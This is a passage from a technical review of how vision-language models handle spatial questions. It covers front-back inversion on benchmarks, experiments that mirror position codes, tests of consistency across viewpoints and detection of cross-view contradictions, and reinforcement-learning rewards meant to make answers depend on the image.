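| SpaceQwen-3B | 50.2 | 56.2 | 49.9 |
| SmolVLM-2.2B | 47.4 | 57.4 | 47.8 |

With 153 front-back questions, the standard error is about 4 points, so only six of the fourteen models are clearly below chance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and SpaceOm are not among the six, though they do reasonably well on left and right. Liao and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that every capable model shows the same three patterns, with front-back answers inverted. The inversion does get stronger with model size in the InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL families.

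Liao and colleagues report that the very high scores in the above-below column also barely depend on the picture. If that holds for Qwen3-VL-8B's 94.6%, the model can infer nearly every answer from the wording of the questions.

### Depth questions without the inversion

On other benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged depth correctly. It scored 99.5% on What'sUp, which asks whether one household object is in front of or behind another, and 72.8% on 3DSRBench, which asks which object is closer to the camera. When the model was given the wrong photograph, both scores dropped to just under 50%. The model can therefore perceive depth order and use it.

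Liao and colleagues suspect that the model and the benchmark use conflicting conventions for "front", but they leave the cause to later work. A simple version of this idea would explain most of their results. English speakers usually call the nearer of two objects the one in front. If "front" in ViewSpatial's answer key means the farther object, because it lies further ahead of the camera, a model that follows ordinary usage will score below chance, and the better it judges depth, the lower it will score.

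Rewording the questions to ask about "closer" and "farther" left accuracy at 33%. But if "front" was translated as "closer" when it meant "farther" in the answer key, the reworded questions would have the same problem. Checking the key against measured distances would show which meaning is correct for "front" there.

The attempts to correct the inversion fit this explanation. In Qwen3-VL-8B, rotating the internal vector by about 180° raised front-back accuracy from 21.4% to 77.1%, about as much as a trained edit did. Reversing every answer would have given 78.6%. The same rotation helped other models much less, and they needed a trained edit.

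### Mirroring the position code

A gray rectangle removes everything at once, so it cannot show whether a model tells left from right by the patches' contents, the position codes or the order of the tokens. In November 2026, Cui and colleagues changed these one at a time.

In their main edit, the researchers change only the encoder's position code and leave every pixel in place. In a picture W patches wide, a patch in column w gets the code for column W − 1 − w. With ten columns numbered from 0, a cup in column 2 gets the code for column 7. They then compare the model's answer with the one it gives when the photograph itself is flipped. If the two match, changing the code was enough to produce the flipped answer.

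The table shows results on 383 left-right questions from CV-Bench. The last two columns cover only questions the model answered correctly both before and after a real flip.

| Model | Original answer matches flipped photograph | Mirrored-code answer matches flipped photograph | Changed by mirroring the encoder's code | Changed by mirroring the language model's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 46.0 | 87.5 | 83.3 | 0.5 |
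| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6 | 93.2 | 95.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3 | 89.6 | 93.9 | 2.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 | 2.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 8.6 | 93.2 | 95.5 | 1.2 |

The reverse experiment gave a consistent result. When the researchers flipped the pixels and then flipped the codes back, Qwen2.5-VL-7B moved away from the flipped-photograph answer on 84% of the questions. Giving all columns the same code in the encoder reduced left-right accuracy to 48–50% in the three models they tested.

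Much of this is expected because, apart from the position code, an encoder treats a patch nearly the same way wherever the patch lies, so mirroring the code has nearly the same effect as moving the patches. The size and location of the effect were not predictable, though. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirroring the code in just the last of the encoder's 32 blocks changed 68% of all left-right answers, compared with 89% when it was mirrored in all of them.

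The main weakness is that CV-Bench offers only two options, so any disturbance that makes a model change its answer produces the "flipped" answer. Shifting the columns by half the width of the picture, which does not mirror them, changed 78–84% of the answers. Random rearrangements changed fewer, but even those that kept the two objects in their original order changed 17–44% of answers. Those that reversed the order changed 19 to 31 percentage points more.

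What'sUp has four options (left, right, on and under), so disruption can also produce an unrelated answer. Mirroring the encoder's code turned "left" into "right" or the reverse on 72–95% of the questions. Of the answers that random rearrangements changed in the Qwen models, only 3–39% switched to the opposite side, compared with 72–91% with the mirror. The direction of the change therefore depends on a coherent layout, but disruption accounts for part of the overall change rate. The mirrored code also lowered the Qwen2.5-VL models' accuracy on counting questions by 16 to 18 points, although a real flip had no effect on it.

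Answers about above and below depend less on the position code. Mirroring the rows changed about 50–70% of them on CV-Bench, and random answering would change half in a two-option test. On What'sUp, mirroring changed 78–84%. Some of the evidence there may lie in the patches themselves, since a picture of an object resting on a table looks different upside down.

### Encoder and language model

Mirroring the language model's position codes changed almost nothing, but this test is weak for Qwen2.5-VL. Its language model encodes columns with such slow rotations that mirroring a picture 36 tokens wide changes no angle by more than 0.006 radians. In InternVL3-2B, the same edit changes the angles by 0.32 radians on average, yet left-right answers stayed the same. Reordering the image tokens also had little effect.

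This applies to a single picture. With two photographs, the encoder's position code cannot show which is which. Cui and colleagues approximated this case in a side experiment, where they cut each picture into left and right halves and had InternVL3-2B encode them separately. Accuracy fell from 73% to 67%, and to 63% when the halves were swapped. The language model does seem to use the order of separately encoded pieces, though weakly.

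*Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulSeT, a benchmark of questions about pairs of views from simulated rooms, each with four answer options. In occlusion restoration, a black box covers an object in one view, and the model has to identify the object using the other view. In distance comparison, the model has to pick the object closest to a given one. In azimuth transfer, the model has to give the direction of a second object from the viewpoint of someone standing at the first camera and facing a first object. Only the other view shows the second object. People scored 51% on azimuth transfer.

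The researchers either removed the position codes, by giving every token the same position, or shuffled them. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, with one set of single-image What'sUp questions for comparison.

| Position code | What'sUp | Occlusion restoration | Distance comparison | Azimuth transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 79.4 | 34.5 | 43.4 | 27.3 |
| Encoder, removed | 11.4 | 25.3 | 26.4 | 34.6 |
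| Encoder, shuffled | 8.5 | 22.5 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| Language model, rows and columns removed | 82.1 | 30.8 | 41.7 | 29.8 |
| Language model, rows and columns shuffled | 78.7 | 26.6 | 38.8 | 30.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that spatial understanding relies mainly on the encoder's position code. The evidence for this is very strong for single pictures. With two pictures, the difference between the effects of the encoder's code and the language model's is much smaller. Shuffling the encoder's code lowered the occlusion restoration score by 12 points and shuffling the language model's lowered it by 8, though the second edit also affected the text tokens. The intact model scored so close to the 25% expected from guessing that its score had little room to fall. On azimuth transfer, the model even improved when its codes were removed, so it can't have been using them well.

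Zhang and colleagues also tested the encoder's rows and columns separately. When they shuffled the rows in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, accuracy stayed at 95% for "left" and "right" but fell to 44% for "front" and 40% for "behind". This fits the tendency to treat height in the picture as distance. The split between rows and columns was less clear in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where removing the column code also ruined most front-behind answers.

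Extra training can improve a model's answers without improving its encoder. SpatialLadder is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained on spatial questions. When Cui and colleagues combined SpatialLadder's language model with the original encoder, the hybrid kept the whole gain on CV-Bench's left-right and above-below questions. A hybrid of SpatialLadder's encoder and the original language model did worse than the original model.

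### Whether the model needs exact locations

A model might compare two objects by first locating each one precisely. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (August 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues tested whether this step is necessary. In 614 What'sUp photographs, they replaced the visual tokens covering one object with an average token computed from unrelated images. They then asked the model to draw a box around the object and, separately, to give its relation to the other object.

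For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replacing the tokens of the object in question reduced the rate of successful boxes from 84.5% to 19.6%, but reduced relation accuracy only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Extending the replacement by one token in every direction lowered the box success rate to 2.6% and relation accuracy to 89.7%. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens left relation accuracy at 94.5%.

So the model needs some information from the object's surroundings, but not an exact box. The experiment doesn't show which of several possible sources provides it. The encoder has already mixed information between patches, so neighbouring tokens may still contain information about the object. The identical average tokens also mark where the object was, and that position could be enough. The remaining object may help too, because if it is at the right edge of the picture, the missing one is probably to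 its left.

Liu and colleagues found that rough location still matters. Relation accuracy fell most when they stopped all later tokens from attending to the object's tokens in every layer. They could read each token's row and column best with a probe around layer 10, but the correct relation appeared in the model's output scores only after layer 19. Only two of the ten attention heads that contributed most to drawing boxes were also among the ten that contributed most to relations.

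Many errors may therefore arise after the model has located the objects. Cui and colleagues repeated questions with the two objects exchanged, so that "where is the cup relative to the bowl?" became "where is the bowl relative to the cup?", which reverses the correct answer. The models gave the same relation both times on 64–93% of the left-right and above-below questions that they got wrong. A model would do this if it ignored the second object named and answered from the first one's place in the picture.

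### Support from the picture and response to a reversal

Causal grounding concerns how an answer responds when the geometry changes, but a gray rectangle removes the geometry instead of changing it. *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates whether the picture adds support for an answer from whether the answer would respond to a picture showing the opposite, two questions that the blank test tends to conflate.

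The July 2026 audit uses yes/no questions. Let r be the model's support for its own answer, measured as the difference in log-probability between that answer and the other one. The picture's contribution is

G = r(photograph) − max[r(no picture), r(gray picture)].

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is the cup left of the bowl?" and "yes" leads by 3 with the photograph, by 2 without any picture and by 1 with a gray one. Then G is 1, and the answer earns credit even though the model would also have answered "yes" without the photograph. Comparing accuracy would miss the photograph's contribution. If "yes" had led by 4 without a picture, G would be −1 and the answer would earn no credit.

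The table shows results for 880 statements, half of them true, about everyday photographs. The last column gives the share of all answers that were correct and still credited after the researchers replaced the photograph with an unrelated one.

| Model | Correct | Correct and credited | Correct, no credit | Credited with an unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.9 | 78.2 | 12.7 | 39.3 |
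| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.4 | 34.4 | 24.0 | 13.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 81.9 | 55.7 | 26.3 | 13.1 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 71.5 | 55.3 | 16.1 | 22.0 |

Credit falls for every model when the photograph is unrelated, as Liu and colleagues stress. But half of it remains for Qwen, so part of the measured support must come from the presence of any normal photograph. Credit also depends on which answer a model prefers when it sees nothing. On another benchmark, the picture added support to 98% of Qwen's "yes" answers but only 39% of its "no" answers.

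An answer that receives no credit may still depend on the picture. Two models can score the same on the original photograph, a gray picture and no picture, yet respond in opposite ways when the objects in the photograph are swapped. None of the first three inputs shows the reversed relation, so no calculation from those scores can reveal this difference.

To measure the response, Liu and colleagues drew simple scenes and added a written note about the objects. The picture and the note could each support the statement, contradict it or leave it open. Of the 1,510 correct answers that both sources supported, 682 earned no credit because the note alone supported them at least as strongly. When the researchers reversed the relation in the picture and kept the note, the model's score moved in the right direction for 91% of these 682 answers, and the answer changed for 32%. An unchanged answer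 is not clearly a mistake, because the note still supports it. Nearly all of the 682 answers came from Qwen and InternVL. Qwen's score always moved in the right direction, and InternVL's did so in 82% of cases.

The same limit applies to the above-below result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model was equally accurate with a gray picture, but that doesn't show how it would answer if shown a photograph of a lamp lying under a table. Cui and colleagues have some evidence on this from CV-Bench. They selected above-below answers that matched the model's answer to a gray picture and did not change when they mirrored the row code. When they turned the photographs upside down, 53% of these answers changed, although the blank test alone would have suggested that they were guesses from the wording. The figure was 27% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 20% for InternVL3-2B.

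A change in accuracy when a gray picture replaces the photograph does not prove grounding either. The front-back answers on ViewSpatial clearly depended on the photographs, but most of them were wrong according to the benchmark's answer key.

Liu and colleagues also made the reversal in real photographs by cutting out two objects and swapping them. Three volunteers checked the edited photographs and approved 108. When a model had answered the original correctly without earning credit, it recognised both objects and their new relation in 25 out of 100 cases. Cutting and pasting leaves visible traces, so models may have failed some of the other 75 because the picture looked odd.

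## The same objects seen from many viewpoints

The distance between two chairs is the same wherever the camera stands. A model that estimates 2 metres from every viewpoint has not necessarily understood the layout of the room, because a model that answers "2 metres" to every question about distance would be just as consistent. *Consistent Yet Wrong* (Bhat and Yamasaki, 2026) tested whether consistent estimates indicate understanding and found that models can give stable answers that are badly wrong.

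### ViewDiag

The ViewDiag test set, from June 2026, has 176 pairs of objects in 80 scenes. Each pair appears in 2 to 10 pictures, which makes 1,308 questions. Of these, 941 come from the computer-generated interiors of Hypersim, 72 from the real interiors of ScanNet, and 295 from KITTI360, a set of street scenes filmed from a car. For each question, the model sees only one picture, with the two objects marked, and estimates the distance between them in metres. The correct distance comes from the depth and camera data recorded with each scene.

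Bhat and Yamasaki measure accuracy by the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|,

where ŷᵢ is the model's answer to question i, yᵢ the true distance and n the number of questions. Two other measures describe how often a model repeats itself. If p(y) is the share of all its answers that equal y, then

top-answer share = max p(y), and effective support = 1 / Σ p(y)².

If a model answers "2 m" in 80% of cases and "3 m" in 20%, its top-answer share is 80% and its effective support is 1/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5. A model that used ten answers equally often would have an effective support of 10.

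| Model | Mean absolute error (m) | Top-answer share (%) | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 4.59 | 1.0 | 450 |
| DepthLM | 5.77 | 3.9 | 147 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 | 19.4 | 12.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 6.40 | 29.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 | 40.1 | 7.2 |
| SpatialRGPT | 7.54 | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 7.79 | 55.5 | 3.2 |

ZoeDepth, which isn't a language model, estimates the depth of every pixel, and a program then computes the distance between the two objects. DepthLM is a vision-language model trained to estimate depth.

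Qwen2-VL gave the same answer to about 525 of the 1,308 questions. No pair of objects has more than ten pictures, so at least 53 different pairs got that answer. The objects in some of those pairs may really have been about the same distance apart, but this much repetition suggests that the answer often depended little on the picture.

Both measures of repetition pool the answers to all questions, so they don't show whether a model gives the same answer for one pair from different views. A perfect model would give one distance per pair, so its effective support could be at most 176. ZoeDepth's 450 is possible only because its estimates for the same pair vary between views. A depth estimator that outputs long decimals will also repeat itself less often than a language model that rounds to the nearest half-metre, even if both are equally accurate. The spread of answers within each pair would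 be a more direct measure. Bhat and Yamasaki plot this spread for some pairs, where several models stay at one wrong value, but they present the plots only as illustrations.

### Rooms and streets

The breakdown in *Supplementary Material for Consistent Yet Wrong* (2026) shows that ZoeDepth's lead comes from the street scenes. The table gives the mean absolute error in metres.

| Model | Hypersim | ScanNet | KITTI360 |
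|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 3.79 | 0.85 | 8.10 |
| DepthLM | 3.14 | 1.24 | 15.34 |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.35 | 0.71 | 16.72 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 3.42 | 0.58 | 17.32 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.65 | 1.03 | 16.57 |
| SpatialRGPT | 3.60 | 0.74 | 21.78 |

ZoeDepth did worse than all five vision-language models on Hypersim and worse than three of them on ScanNet. One of those three, SpatialRGPT, gave the same answer to 64% of the ScanNet questions. Repeating an answer causes little error if most of the true distances are close to it.

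The street scenes make up 23% of the questions but account for 61% of InternVL3's total error. On average, its answers were off by 0.7 m when the true distance was under 2 m and by 60 m when it was between 50 and 100 m.

### Different internal states behind the same answer

Bhat and Yamasaki also examined the internal states of three models. They sampled 512 pairs of views for which a model had given the same distance, to within 0.1 m, and compared vectors summarising its internal state for each view. The vector hardly changed in SpatialRGPT, but it changed clearly in every sampled pair in Qwen2-VL-7B and DepthLM. They call this second pattern "decision collapse", because the model's internal state reflects the new view but its answer stays the same.

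But a correct model would show that pattern too, since the distance stays the same across the different pictures. DepthLM had the lowest error of the vision-language models, yet it falls in the same category as Qwen2-VL in this comparison. SpatialRGPT's result is more suspicious, because a change of viewpoint should have some effect inside a model that uses the picture. How much of that effect can appear in the vector depends on which tokens went into it.

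### Stable because correct, or stable anyway

The true distance is constant across views, so a correct model would give stable estimates. Bhat and Yamasaki accept this and treat consistency as informative only together with accuracy and evidence that the answer depends on the picture. ViewDiag is an invariance test with known correct answers, so it can distinguish estimates that are stable and correct from those that are stable but wrong. It can't show directly whether an answer would change if the scene did. Testing that would require moving one of the chairs a metre further away, photographing the room again and checking whether the estimate changed by the right amount.

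Their combined score doesn't solve this problem. It multiplies the mean absolute error by the top-answer share, and lower scores are better. InternVL3's error is only 1.4 times ZoeDepth's, but its combined score is 27 times as high (1.21 against 0.046), so nearly all of the difference comes from repetition. A program that gave a different random number every time could be wrong by 40 m on average and still score 40/1308, or 0.03, which is better than ZoeDepth. Bhat and Yamasaki call the score heuristic and report its components separately.

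Consistency can still be useful for training. In *The Art of Interrogation*, Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen2.5-VL-7B for consistent answers without using any correct answers. Its accuracy on true/false questions about single photographs rose from 63.4% to 76.8%, close to the 79.6% it reached when the reward used correct answers. Many of their checks were reversal tests, such as mirroring the photograph, so a model that always answers "true" would fail them.

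A distance in metres has no opposite, so for distance estimates Uscidda and colleagues could use only invariance tests. The reward for two answers y and y′ was

1 − |y − y′| / max(y, y′),

which gives full marks to a model that always answers "2 metres". The trained model scored 39.1%, compared with 41.4% for training on correct distances. These scores are close, but they don't rule out collapse to a few favourite answers. Each answer earned 1 minus its error as a fraction of the true distance, with a minimum of zero. If the true distances were 1, 2 and 4 m equally often, always answering "2 metres" would earn 0, 1 and 0.5, an average of 50%.

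### Newer models and distance

Bhat and Yamasaki tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and the best current models estimate distances much more accurately. *Seeking in Space* (November 2026) tests models that explore a scene before answering. After following a route that showed them all the evidence they needed, GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates within 25% of the true distance 89% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 84% of the time. Their typical estimate was about 5% too short, and 20 of the 23 models tested tended to underestimate. The scenes and questions differ from ViewDiag's, but a model could hardly reach this accuracy by repeating the same few distances, unless the true distances were very similar.

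Small models still get much of their score without the images. *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.46 with the images and 0.29 without them when judging distances between objects, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

*Seeking in Space* also used linked questions to check whether models contradicted themselves. The proprietary models violated at most 2.9% of the constraints linking distance comparisons, but 10–37% of those linking left-right questions asked from mirrored perspectives.

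### Finding the view that doesn't fit

A model can answer every ViewDiag question without comparing views. Other tests include a contradiction between the views, so the answer depends on how they relate.

Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, gave models two views of a room and asked which object didn't fit. To create each of the 615 problems, they erased an object from the second view and pasted in the same object from a third view, taken from another angle. In results from April 2026, people found the object 84.8% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5, found it 34.2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 7.9%. Pasting can leave mismatched edges or lighting, so a model might find some of the objects from the second picture alone.

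*Same Space or Not*, from October 2026, avoids pasting by rendering every picture from a three-dimensional scene. Each of its 1,000 questions has four views, three of the original room and one of the room after a single edit. The edit might, for example, swap two objects or rotate one. Both versions of the room look plausible on their own, so the model has to find the view that contradicts the other three. At least two of the original views must show the edited area clearly enough to establish what changed.

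The researchers also chose views that differ for reasons other than editing. In one example, a basketball is missing from two pictures. The edited one shows the spot where the ball should be, while in the other that spot is outside the frame. When the researchers used 17 image encoders to pick the picture that looks least like the others, this method found the edited view 17–22% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing.

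Ten people each answered 100 of the questions and were right 83.3% of the time. GPT-6 Astra Pro was the best of six models with 39.7%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with 24.2%. A stricter measure, "true solve", counts a correct choice only if the model's explanation gives valid and sufficient evidence for it. The table shows percentages by type of edit.

| Edit | People | Astra Pro, correct choice | Astra Pro, true solve |
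|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 97.0 | 92.1 | 85.1 |
| Object's appearance changed | 97.0 | 83.2 | 78.2 |
| Whole room mirrored | 95.0 | 64.4 | 56.4 |
| Object deleted | 98.0 | 61.4 | 57.4 |
| Object moved | 71.6 | 27.2 | 20.4 |
| Object turned | 76.0 | 7.2 | 5.2 |

Astra scores far below chance on turned objects, so something must have drawn it to the wrong views, and the distractor views are a likely cause. In their errors on a separate set of 100 development questions, five other models chose the distractors much more often than the remaining original views. When the researchers replaced the distractor with a clear frontal view of the edited area, Astra found every swap and deletion, and its accuracy on moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%. Astra can therefore detect many of these changes when one view shows the original arrangement plainly, but it has more difficulty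 relating less convenient views to each other.

Across the six models, 29.5% of the correct choices lacked sufficient evidence. True solve depends only on the model's written explanation, so it may miss cases where the model found the edit but described it badly.

### Supplying the camera positions

Given each camera's position, a model could work out where an unmoved object should appear in every view. The researchers tested how much this information would help Astra Pro on 100 of the questions. In one condition, they told it how to compare the views, for example by using fixed landmarks. In another, they added the true position, direction and lens data of each camera. They also tried giving it a list of the six possible edits, and had it build its own rough three-dimensional reconstruction with programming tools.

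| Help given | Correct choice (%) | True solve (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 24 | 12 |
| Comparison instructions | 40 | 23 |
| List of possible edits | 44 | 32 |
| Comparison instructions and list of edits | 48 | 34 |
| Own reconstruction | 47 | 34 |
| Comparison instructions and true camera data | 61 | 48 |

The first row is a poor baseline because the researchers selected the questions by Astra's original results, 76 wrong and 24 right. A second attempt might well have scored higher without any help. The run with the comparison instructions is a better baseline because it was new. Compared with that run, the camera data raised the share of correct choices by 21 points and true solve by 25.

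The camera data helped most on moved objects, where Astra's correct choices rose from 4 to 14 out of 20, and all 14 had a valid explanation. On turned objects, correct choices rose from 3 to 7 out of 18, but only 4 of the 7 had a valid explanation. On swaps, they fell slightly. Not knowing the camera positions therefore explains part of the failure, especially for moved objects, but even with exact positions, Astra gave a valid solution to fewer than half of the questions.

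Raw accuracy overstates how much training on the task helped. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 700 of the questions and tested it on 201 from other rooms. Its accuracy rose from 21.9% to 33.3% when it was trained only on the correct letters, and to 41.8% when it was also trained on explanations. Always choosing B would have scored 29.4%. The researchers then asked each test question four times, with the edited view under a different letter each time. The model trained on letters alone answered only 3.0% of the questions correctly all four times, and the model also trained on explanations answered 11.9% correctly all four times.

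### Differences that are not contradictions

Two views of the same room usually show different things, so a model that treats every difference as a contradiction will often be wrong. The consistency task in *OneScene-Bench*, also from October 2026, tests whether models can tell contradictions from compatible differences. Its 300 questions use pairs of real photographs, and an image generator added an object or a visible flaw to one photograph in each pair. In half of the pairs, the addition is in an area that both photographs show, so its absence from the other photograph is a contradiction. In the other half, it is in an area that only the edited photograph shows, so the photographs remain compatible. Because every pair contains an edit, the model cannot answer just by detecting it and has to work out whether the other camera could have seen that area.

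The twelve models scored between 47.0% and 55.7%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 54.3%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 49.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 55.3%. Since half of the pairs are compatible, accuracy has a simple form:

accuracy = ½ + ½ [P(yes | compatible) − P(yes | contradictory)],

where "yes" means that the model calls the pair consistent. GPT-5.5 therefore said "yes" only about 9 percentage points more often for compatible pairs than for contradictory ones. With 300 questions the standard error of a score near 50% is about 3 points, so even the highest scores are weak evidence of any ability.

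A model can score 50% either by missing every edit and always answering "yes", or by detecting every edit, treating each as a contradiction, and always answering "no". The prompt may encourage the second mistake, because it lists an "extra object" as an example of an inconsistency and doesn't mention that the object may be outside the other camera's view. A clearer prompt might raise some scores, though not for the two models that answered "yes" to everything.

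Most of the same models did well when asked which of two objects is closer to a third, using evidence spread over two views. GPT-5.5 scored 92.7% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 89.7%. But models can answer some of these questions from the objects' names alone. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 85.3% with the photographs and 63.7% without them, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

Adding more views doesn't steadily help either. The researchers also asked four open models to count objects that were all visible in every photograph, increasing the number of photographs from two to six. For all four models, accuracy rose at first but peaked before the sixth photograph. Each new view gives a model another chance to spot an object it had missed, but also to count the same object twice.

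## Rewards for depending on the picture

When the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO reinforces a shortcut that gets the right answer as strongly as it reinforces correct spatial reasoning. A small calculation shows how the shortcut can then displace the reasoning.

A model might produce eight answers to each question such as whether the cup is left or right of the bowl as seen from the second camera. In four, it copies the order from the first picture. In the other four, it reasons about the geometry, and gets it right in three.

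When the cameras stand side by side, copying gives the right answer, and seven of the eight answers are right. Each right answer gets an advantage of +0.38, whether or not it was copied, and the wrong one gets −2.65. When the cameras face each other, the four copied answers are wrong and get −0.77 each, while the three right answers get +1.29 each.

Copying therefore averages +0.38 on the first kind of question and −0.77 on the second, while working out the geometry averages −0.38 and +0.77. If the cameras stand side by side in 80% of the training questions, copying averages +0.15 overall, so training makes it more common. This is expected, since copying is right 80% of the time and the geometry 75%. But copying would still gain if it were right only 70% of the time, less often than the geometry, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation.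 The standard deviation is small when nearly all the answers are right, so the questions where copying works get extra weight.

*Thinking with Deltas* (2026) reports that a model trained with GRPO kept nearly 94% of its performance when plain black or white images replaced the pictures. Several methods therefore add a second reward for answers that depend on the picture. An early one, PAPO (*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, 2025), hides random parts of the picture during training and rewards the model when this changes the probabilities of its answers.

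### Counterfactual Policy Optimization

Random masking can miss the objects that matter. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CFPO*, use the model's own attention to choose what to suppress. Their method, Counterfactual Policy Optimization, first looks at the attention weights aᵢⱼ from each question token i to each image token j. It marks the weights that lie more than two standard deviations above the mean:

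Mᵢⱼ = 1 if aᵢⱼ > μ + 2σ, and 0 otherwise.

An attention layer normally computes Z = AV, where A is the table of weights and V holds the tokens' vectors. CFPO runs the model a second time with

Z′ = [A ⊙ (1 − M)] V + [A ⊙ M] V̄,

where V̄ holds the average vector of all the image tokens. Suppose the word "cup" in the question gives a weight of 0.3 to a patch that shows the cup. The weight stays at 0.3, but it now brings in an average of the whole picture instead of the cup.

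The model can still use visual information in the second run, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a blind prediction from language alone. The unmarked patches keep their contents, and the answer's tokens can still attend to the cup directly because the mask covers only the question's tokens.

The method then compares the probability of the same answer in the two runs. If r is the normal probability divided by the probability after suppression, the change is

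K = r − log r − 1.

Yu and colleagues use K to estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, r is 1.8 and K is 0.21. If it stays the same, K is zero. Training maximises

J = J_GRPO + γK − ηE,

averaged over the sampled answers. J_GRPO is the usual objective, including its penalty for moving too far from the original model. E is the log-probability of the answer, and subtracting it keeps the model from becoming too certain. The best setting with GRPO was γ = 0.02 without the last term.

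The table shows average accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B after training on about 39,000 questions. DAPO is a variant of GRPO without the penalty for moving away from the original model.

| Training | Real-world pictures | Mathematics and logic | All ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 26.2 | 29.7 |
| GRPO | 60.0 | 47.7 | 53.9 |
| GRPO with PAPO | 60.6 | 48.6 | 54.6 |
| GRPO with CFPO | 61.0 | 49.6 | 55.3 |
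| DAPO | 61.8 | 49.5 | 55.6 |
| DAPO with PAPO | 61.7 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| DAPO with CFPO | 63.3 | 53.7 | 58.5 |

Ordinary GRPO raised the average by 24 points, and the new term added another 1.4 points to GRPO and 2.9 to DAPO. The gain was larger for Qwen3-VL-2B, which averaged 55.9% with the new term on another set of benchmarks, compared with 46.8% for GRPO. But Yu and colleagues took the GRPO score from the PAPO paper instead of running the training themselves, so some of that gap may come from differences in set-up.

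The ten benchmarks test whether a model can tell if an object is present, read a sign, work out how many benches there would be if someone added two, and solve problems with diagrams. None is a dedicated test of where objects are relative to each other, and none tests reasoning across several views.

The ablations changed one choice at a time. Replacing the marked vectors with noise gave an average of 55.0%, and replacing them with the average text token gave 53.9%, no better than GRPO alone. Moving the threshold to one standard deviation gave 54.6%, and moving it to three gave 54.4%. Yu and colleagues did not try marking the same number of weights at random, so it is unclear how much the choice of salient patches matters.

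The strength of the term matters too, because K has no upper limit. With DAPO and no entropy term, raising γ from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered the average from 57.4% to 56.4%, and the model's answers lost their variety late in training. The second run also makes each training step about 54% slower.

The trained model can still give confused reasoning with a correct answer. In one example that Yu and colleagues present as a success, the model was asked how many pieces of pizza would remain if half were eaten. It correctly answered two, but explained that one slice would remain "from each half" and that all the slices had been taken out.

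### Stronger dependence on the wrong cue

K is calculated without using the correct answer. If the probability of "left" falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when CFPO suppresses the salient patches, K is 0.21 whether "left" is right or wrong. K is also positive when suppression makes an answer more likely, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 gives 0.14. Training therefore still needs the reward for correct answers to tell right answers from wrong ones, but that reward cannot distinguish a shortcut from geometric reasoning when both give the same answer.

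A model might judge which object is farther away by picking the higher one. Its answer depends on the picture, so it becomes a guess if suppression hides the objects' heights. If training makes the model more confident in this rule, the probability of its usual answer might rise from 0.7 to 0.95 while the probability after suppression stays at 0.5. K would then rise from 0.06 to 0.26, although the model still wouldn't judge depth. Because the height rule is usually right, the reward for correct answers also reinforces it.

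In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (November 2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues make the same objection to rewarding visual dependence. They reported that the total attention a model gave to the picture hardly predicted whether its answer was correct, with an AUROC of about 54%. Where the attention went predicted correctness better. They averaged the attention maps of a model's correct answers to a question, did the same for its wrong answers, and compared new answers with both averages, which gave an AUROC of 71%.

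The training method gives more weight to correct answers whose attention resembles the first average and to wrong answers whose attention resembles the second. On CV-Bench, which was not used in training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 80.8% before training, 85.0% after GRPO and 87.5% with the new method. For Qwen3.5-9B, the scores were 87.9%, 87.8% and 89.0%. But an attention map shows which patches an answer drew on, not how the model used them, so a model using the height rule could attend to the same cup and bowl as one judging depth.

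*Faithful-MR1* (2026) hides annotated regions of the picture to find the words in the response whose predictions change. It then rewards attention to the picture at those words, but only if the answer is correct. *Thinking with Deltas* also rewards a model for keeping its predictions stable under harmless changes to the picture. A model that uses the height rule can still earn both rewards. Ruling out the height rule would take training pairs in which it gives a wrong answer, much as permuting the images makes a fixed preference for option A produce wrong answers.

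### Descriptions that can stand in for the picture

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for describing the picture well enough to answer the question from the description alone. The model first sees the picture and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. It then receives only the question and its own description, and answers again. Each correct answer earns a reward. The method computes separate advantages for the two rounds and weights them equally.

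This reward requires more than a change in probabilities, because a description that leaves out the relevant objects will often lead to a wrong second answer. But a model can guess the second answer or infer it from the question's wording. The description can also state the conclusion, such as "The cup is left of the bowl", which is enough to answer the question even if the model copied the order from the wrong picture.

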